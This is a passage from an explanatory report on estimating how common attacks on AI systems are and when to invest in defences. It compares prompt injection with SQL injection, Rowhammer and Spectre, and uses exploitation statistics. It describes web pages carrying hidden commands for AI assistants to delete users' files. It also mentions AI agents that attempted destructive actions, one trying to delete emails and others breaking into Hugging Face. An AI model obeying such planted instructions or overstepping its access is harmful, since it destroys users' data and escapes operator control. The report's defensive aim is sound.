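The three factors also affect each other. Attackers try more often when attempts succeed or when they stand to gain more, so 20,000 new assistants that can send money would probably attract more attempts each than 10,000 older spam filters. Defenders also respond to attacks. The formula is therefore more useful for sorting evidence than for producing a reliable number.

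### What has changed since 2025

Exposure is growing. In Verizon's data, regular use of AI by employees tripled in a year, but an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email hasn't created a system that an outsider can attack. For prompt injection, N is the number of models that read text from outsiders and can act on it or reach private data, and nobody has measured that number.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a review for the security company VulnCheck, reports that companies increasingly give AI products access to sensitive information and key infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 28 flaws in AI products that attackers had exploited, and it saw 10 of them used against servers it had deliberately left vulnerable. Attackers who broke in through LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and stole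 credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. These break-ins fail the model test, but they show that criminals already look for AI systems.

The best evidence on attempts comes from Google. According to SecurityWeek, the company's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of prompt injection, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. One three-month comparison is not enough to establish a trend, but if the number kept rising at that rate, it would about triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3).

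Most of the hidden instructions Google found were not attacks. They included pranks, search engine optimisation and attempts to keep AI agents away. Some pages did contain commands for AI assistants to delete all the files on their users' machines. Google considers this simple injection "unlikely to succeed", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that also looked for such pages, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling.

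These counts are only a rough guide to a, because a page might have thousands of agents reading it or none. A search for known patterns will also miss new ones, and Common Crawl doesn't contain private emails, which carried the attack in the Copilot demonstration.

The success rate is the least certain of the three. Alina Oprea, who helped write the US government's taxonomy of attacks, told NIST that most of them are "fairly easy to mount" and that an attacker can poison a model by controlling a few dozen training samples. According to daily.dev's summary, *AI threats in the wild*, Google expects more capable agents and cheaper automation to make prompt injection more common and more sophisticated.

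Defences against prompt injection remain incomplete. The blogger h-ludens reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection* that OpenAI thinks the problem may never be fully solved. Requiring a person to approve payments might not reduce the number of successful attacks (N × a × s), because the model could obey the attacker just as often, but each success would cost less.

The evidence suggests that successful prompt injections will increase, because exposure and attempts are both rising and there is no sign that success rates are falling fast enough to compensate. The evidence is too thin to predict whether the increase will be twofold or fiftyfold.

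### How often demonstrated flaws get used

Ordinary software has a much longer record than machine learning of what happens after someone discovers a weakness. Researchers and companies publish known flaws under CVE numbers, and security firms track which ones attackers use. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* covers 237,687 published flaws and finds that attackers had exploited about 6%. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* gives the number of exploited flaws behind that figure as 13,807 and describes the rate as steady. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, April 2026) gives a similar range of 5–7%.

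Newer flaws have lower exploitation rates, partly because attackers have had less time to use them. VulnCheck (2026) reports that barely 1% of flaws disclosed in 2025 have been exploited. Few exploited flaws spread widely. Cyentia found that half of them never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than 10% of organisations.

Demonstrations greatly outnumber real attacks. VulnCheck found exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, though some of it was AI-generated and didn't work. That year it also added 884 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, and about 420 of them had 2025 CVE numbers. Even if all 420 had exploit code, they would make up only about 4% of the flaws that did. But attackers don't need a public demonstration. About a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in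 January 2026.

More discoveries don't necessarily lead to more attacks. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number newly known to be exploited rose only 10%. Garrity also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. This suggests that attackers are limited by their time or interest rather than by the supply of flaws. Another thousand papers on attacking machine learning would likewise be weak evidence that criminals will attack more models.

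A CVE number usually refers to one flaw in one product, whereas prompt injection is a method that works against many products, so the 6% figure does not give the chance that prompt injection will become common. A closer comparison is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Both attacks work because software treats an outsider's text as an instruction. SQL injection is now familiar enough that VERIS has a code for it. Developers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but they have no equally reliable way to prevent prompt injection in a language model.

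### Attacks that stayed rare

Rowhammer is the best-known example of an attack that researchers have demonstrated many times and criminals have hardly used. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge. A program that repeatedly reads the same rows of memory can drain charge from neighbouring rows and change the bits stored there, including bits it has no permission to touch. Researchers first studied the effect in 2014. Google's Project Zero team published the first attacks in 2015, and tens of later papers described further attacks, according to the retrospective *RowHammer* (2019).

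Its prediction that researchers would find many more attacks was right. By 2025 they could take full control of a standard desktop computer with recent DDR5 memory in as little as 109 seconds (The Hacker News, 2025). But *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field, concludes that Rowhammer had not yet caused severe real-world consequences, and credits the people working on defences. If that explanation is right, the number of attacks is low partly because people took the warnings seriously, so it does not prove that the warnings were unnecessary.

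Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, tested another explanation, that the attack is hard to automate. They handed out thousands of USB sticks with software that automatically tries seven Rowhammer tools. Volunteers sent back 1,006 results from 822 computers. The software changed bits in 126 cases, or 12.5%, compared with 18% to 100% of the hardware in earlier laboratory studies. In more than half of cases, it couldn't work out how the computer arranges its memory, information that most of the tools need.

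Real attackers would probably do worse than 12.5%. The USB system came with a memory setting that the DDR4 tools need, and an intruder usually can't enable that setting without special privileges. Changing a bit is also only the first stage of an attack. Even so, Heckel and colleagues think that 12.5% is enough to interest criminals and that better tools could raise the share to 20–40%. So an attack can stay rare for a decade and then become practical because someone improves the software.

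Spectre has a similar history. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that an attacker can steer those guesses and use the traces they leave to read another program's secrets. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (May 2025) stated that the company knew of no real-world exploits of this family of flaws. This is weaker evidence than an independent search would be, because Intel makes many of the affected processors and victims might not notice an attack that only reads memory.

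There are good reasons to expect few attacks, though. VUSec, a research group that studies such flaws, points out that Spectre attacks require expertise, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only if the attacker shares a processor with the victim. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025) explains that an attacker who can already install malware on a personal computer has simpler ways to steal data.

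The exception is cloud computing, where strangers rent space on the same machine. This sharing increased exposure to Spectre, though the flaw itself did not change. VUSec combined two flaws known since 2018 and stole another customer's cryptographic key on Google Cloud within hours. Root describes a second attack that reads only 32 bytes a second on some AMD processors, which is still fast enough to read a typical 32-byte encryption key in one second once the attacker has found it.

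Like Rowhammer and Spectre, gradient-based evasion and model inversion require expertise and often give uncertain results, and attackers who want money or data usually have easier methods. Prompt injection has few of these obstacles because it takes only ordinary language and can lead directly to money or private files. The long period of few reported attacks after Rowhammer's disclosure is therefore a reasonable precedent for some attacks on machine learning, but not for prompt injection.

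### Recent attacks predict further attacks

Past exploitation can help predict exploitation in the near future. For the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon and a research partner studied about 1,000 software flaws over six years, which gave them roughly 1.4 million observations. For each flaw on each day, they recorded how long it had been since the last known exploitation and whether attackers used the flaw again within the next 30 days.

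The probability that attackers will exploit a flaw again falls by about half after 30 days without activity, halves again at 90 days, and halves once more at around nine months. For example, a hypothetical 40% probability would drop to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. After about a year without activity, the probability is roughly the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited.

Whether a flaw will be attacked again depends on how recently it was last attacked, not on its age. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts used flaws published more than ten years earlier. In Verizon's data, attackers used nearly half of the flaws almost constantly, and four fifths of those dated from before 2024.

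If the result roughly holds for machine learning, a confirmed attack last month should raise a forecast more than one from three years ago. But the halving times may not carry over. Verizon's team attributes the pattern partly to the work of developing exploits and maintaining servers to scan for targets, which limits how many flaws attackers can use at once. Someone who writes hidden instructions needs much less equipment. The team also warns that AI tools could lift this limit for ordinary flaws by automating the work.

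The model also can't predict a first attack, because its data on each flaw begin only after someone has exploited it. It therefore can't be used to estimate how long model extraction, for example, will go without a confirmed victim.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Gartner forecast quoted earlier, that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples, leaves out the important word "AI". The software company BMC reproduces the forecast as "30% of all AI cyberattacks". Other writers dropped "AI", including Hiter (2021) in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*.

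BMC uses "AI cyberattacks" to mean attacks on AI systems, so the original forecast is much less dramatic than the misquoted one and almost impossible to check. It predicts only the share of these attacks that would use certain methods, so it would have been right if three out of ten attacks worldwide had used them, or three million out of ten million. The small number of such attacks in breach data therefore contradicts the misquoted forecast but not the original.

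According to SC Media, Gartner repeated the 30% figure in October 2022 and added that two in five organisations would have had an AI security or privacy breach, with a quarter of those breaches coming from adversarial attacks. That is 10% of organisations. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* reports similar figures from a Gartner survey: 41% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident, and 27% of the incidents were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. That would be about 11% of organisations if each of those affected had one incident. The survey is only weak support for the forecast, because the figures are so similar that the forecast may simply have restated them, and because an attack on "infrastructure" could be an ordinary break-in.

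*How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?* (Dash, 2023) still quoted the 30% forecast in the future tense in August 2023, after its end date had passed, and left out the date. A forecast with no population, count or end date can't be proven wrong, so people can keep repeating it.

Garrity checked a more recent warning, from April 2026, in which Anthropic said that AI systems that find software flaws could help attackers hijack systems or steal data. By the end of June, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence, but cautions that this could change. A few months is a short test, because the median exploited flaw took 80 days to reach VulnCheck's list. The check also ended before July, when OpenAI's agents used a previously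 unknown flaw on their way into Hugging Face.

### Waiting for evidence or acting before it

A company that defends itself too early may waste money preparing for an attack that never comes, or may choose the wrong defence. For example, a company that spent 2020 hardening its image classifiers against gradient attacks would have gained no protection against prompt injection.

Early defence also competes with work on known threats. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as exploited, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days, according to Verizon's report. Using evidence to decide what to fix reduces the work. Cyentia found that choosing flaws by a daily forecast of exploitation achieved the same coverage as fixing every flaw with a high severity score, with one sixth of the work.

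That is a strong argument for waiting when good evidence arrives quickly. The forecasting system learns from millions of observations of daily exploitation, but nothing comparable exists for attacks on models. An attack in November 2025 can't appear in Verizon's study before the 2027 edition, and will appear then only if someone recognises it. Even for ordinary flaws, evidence of attacks sometimes comes too late. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws VulnCheck listed in early 2026 by the day each flaw was published.

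Waiting does the most harm when a company can't fix the problem later. A company can withdraw an assistant's access to the payment system in an afternoon. But it can't patch vulnerable memory chips, and NIST points out that making a model unlearn specific bad examples can be difficult. Checking training data is therefore more useful before training than after the first reported victim.

For a company that cares only about average cost, early action is worthwhile when C < qL, where C is the cost of the defence, q is the probability of an attack before the company could react, and L is the loss the defence would prevent. Suppose an attack would cost USD 200,000, as the trading-bot theft reportedly did. Having a person approve large payments, at a cost of USD 5,000, would then be worthwhile if q exceeds 2.5%. A USD 500,000 retraining project would not be worthwhile just to prevent that one loss,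 because it costs more than the loss.

Some defences are worth having even if no attacker ever appears. Gartner's *How to Make AI Trustworthy* argues that measures against malicious hackers also limit the damage when ordinary users introduce mistakes. For example, limiting what an agent can delete would help both against a hidden instruction and in cases like that of the Meta researcher whose agent tried to delete her emails.

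Most companies would do better to adopt cheap, general limits now and wait for evidence before paying for expensive protection against one type of attack. The exceptions are defences they could not add later and defences for models that protect very large sums of money.

### What should change a forecast

The observations below would affect different parts of the estimate, and some that sound alarming should change it very little.

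| Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Several confirmed victims of the same hidden instruction | Higher: attackers are reusing a method that works |
| Criminals selling ready-made prompt injection tools | Higher: attempts become cheaper |
| Many more companies letting agents pay or send email without approval | Higher: more exposed systems and larger gains |
| Operators' logs showing that models obey a shrinking share of hidden instructions | Lower, unless attempts rise faster |
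| A random audit of breaches, with full logs, that finds no attacks on models | Lower for breaches, but no change for attacks that disclose no data |
| Another laboratory demonstration of a known attack | Little change, unless it makes the attack cheaper, easier to automate or possible with less access |
| A jump in recorded cases just after a new reporting law or VERIS code | Little change until someone separates better recording from more attacks |

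Investigators should compare the number of attacks they find with the number they would expect to find if the forecast were right. In the invented case above, a forecast of 120 successful attacks a year implies about 30 in three months. If investigators could detect every attack and found only two, the forecast would be far too high. But if they could detect only one in 20, they would expect to find one or two, so finding two would be no reason to lower the forecast.
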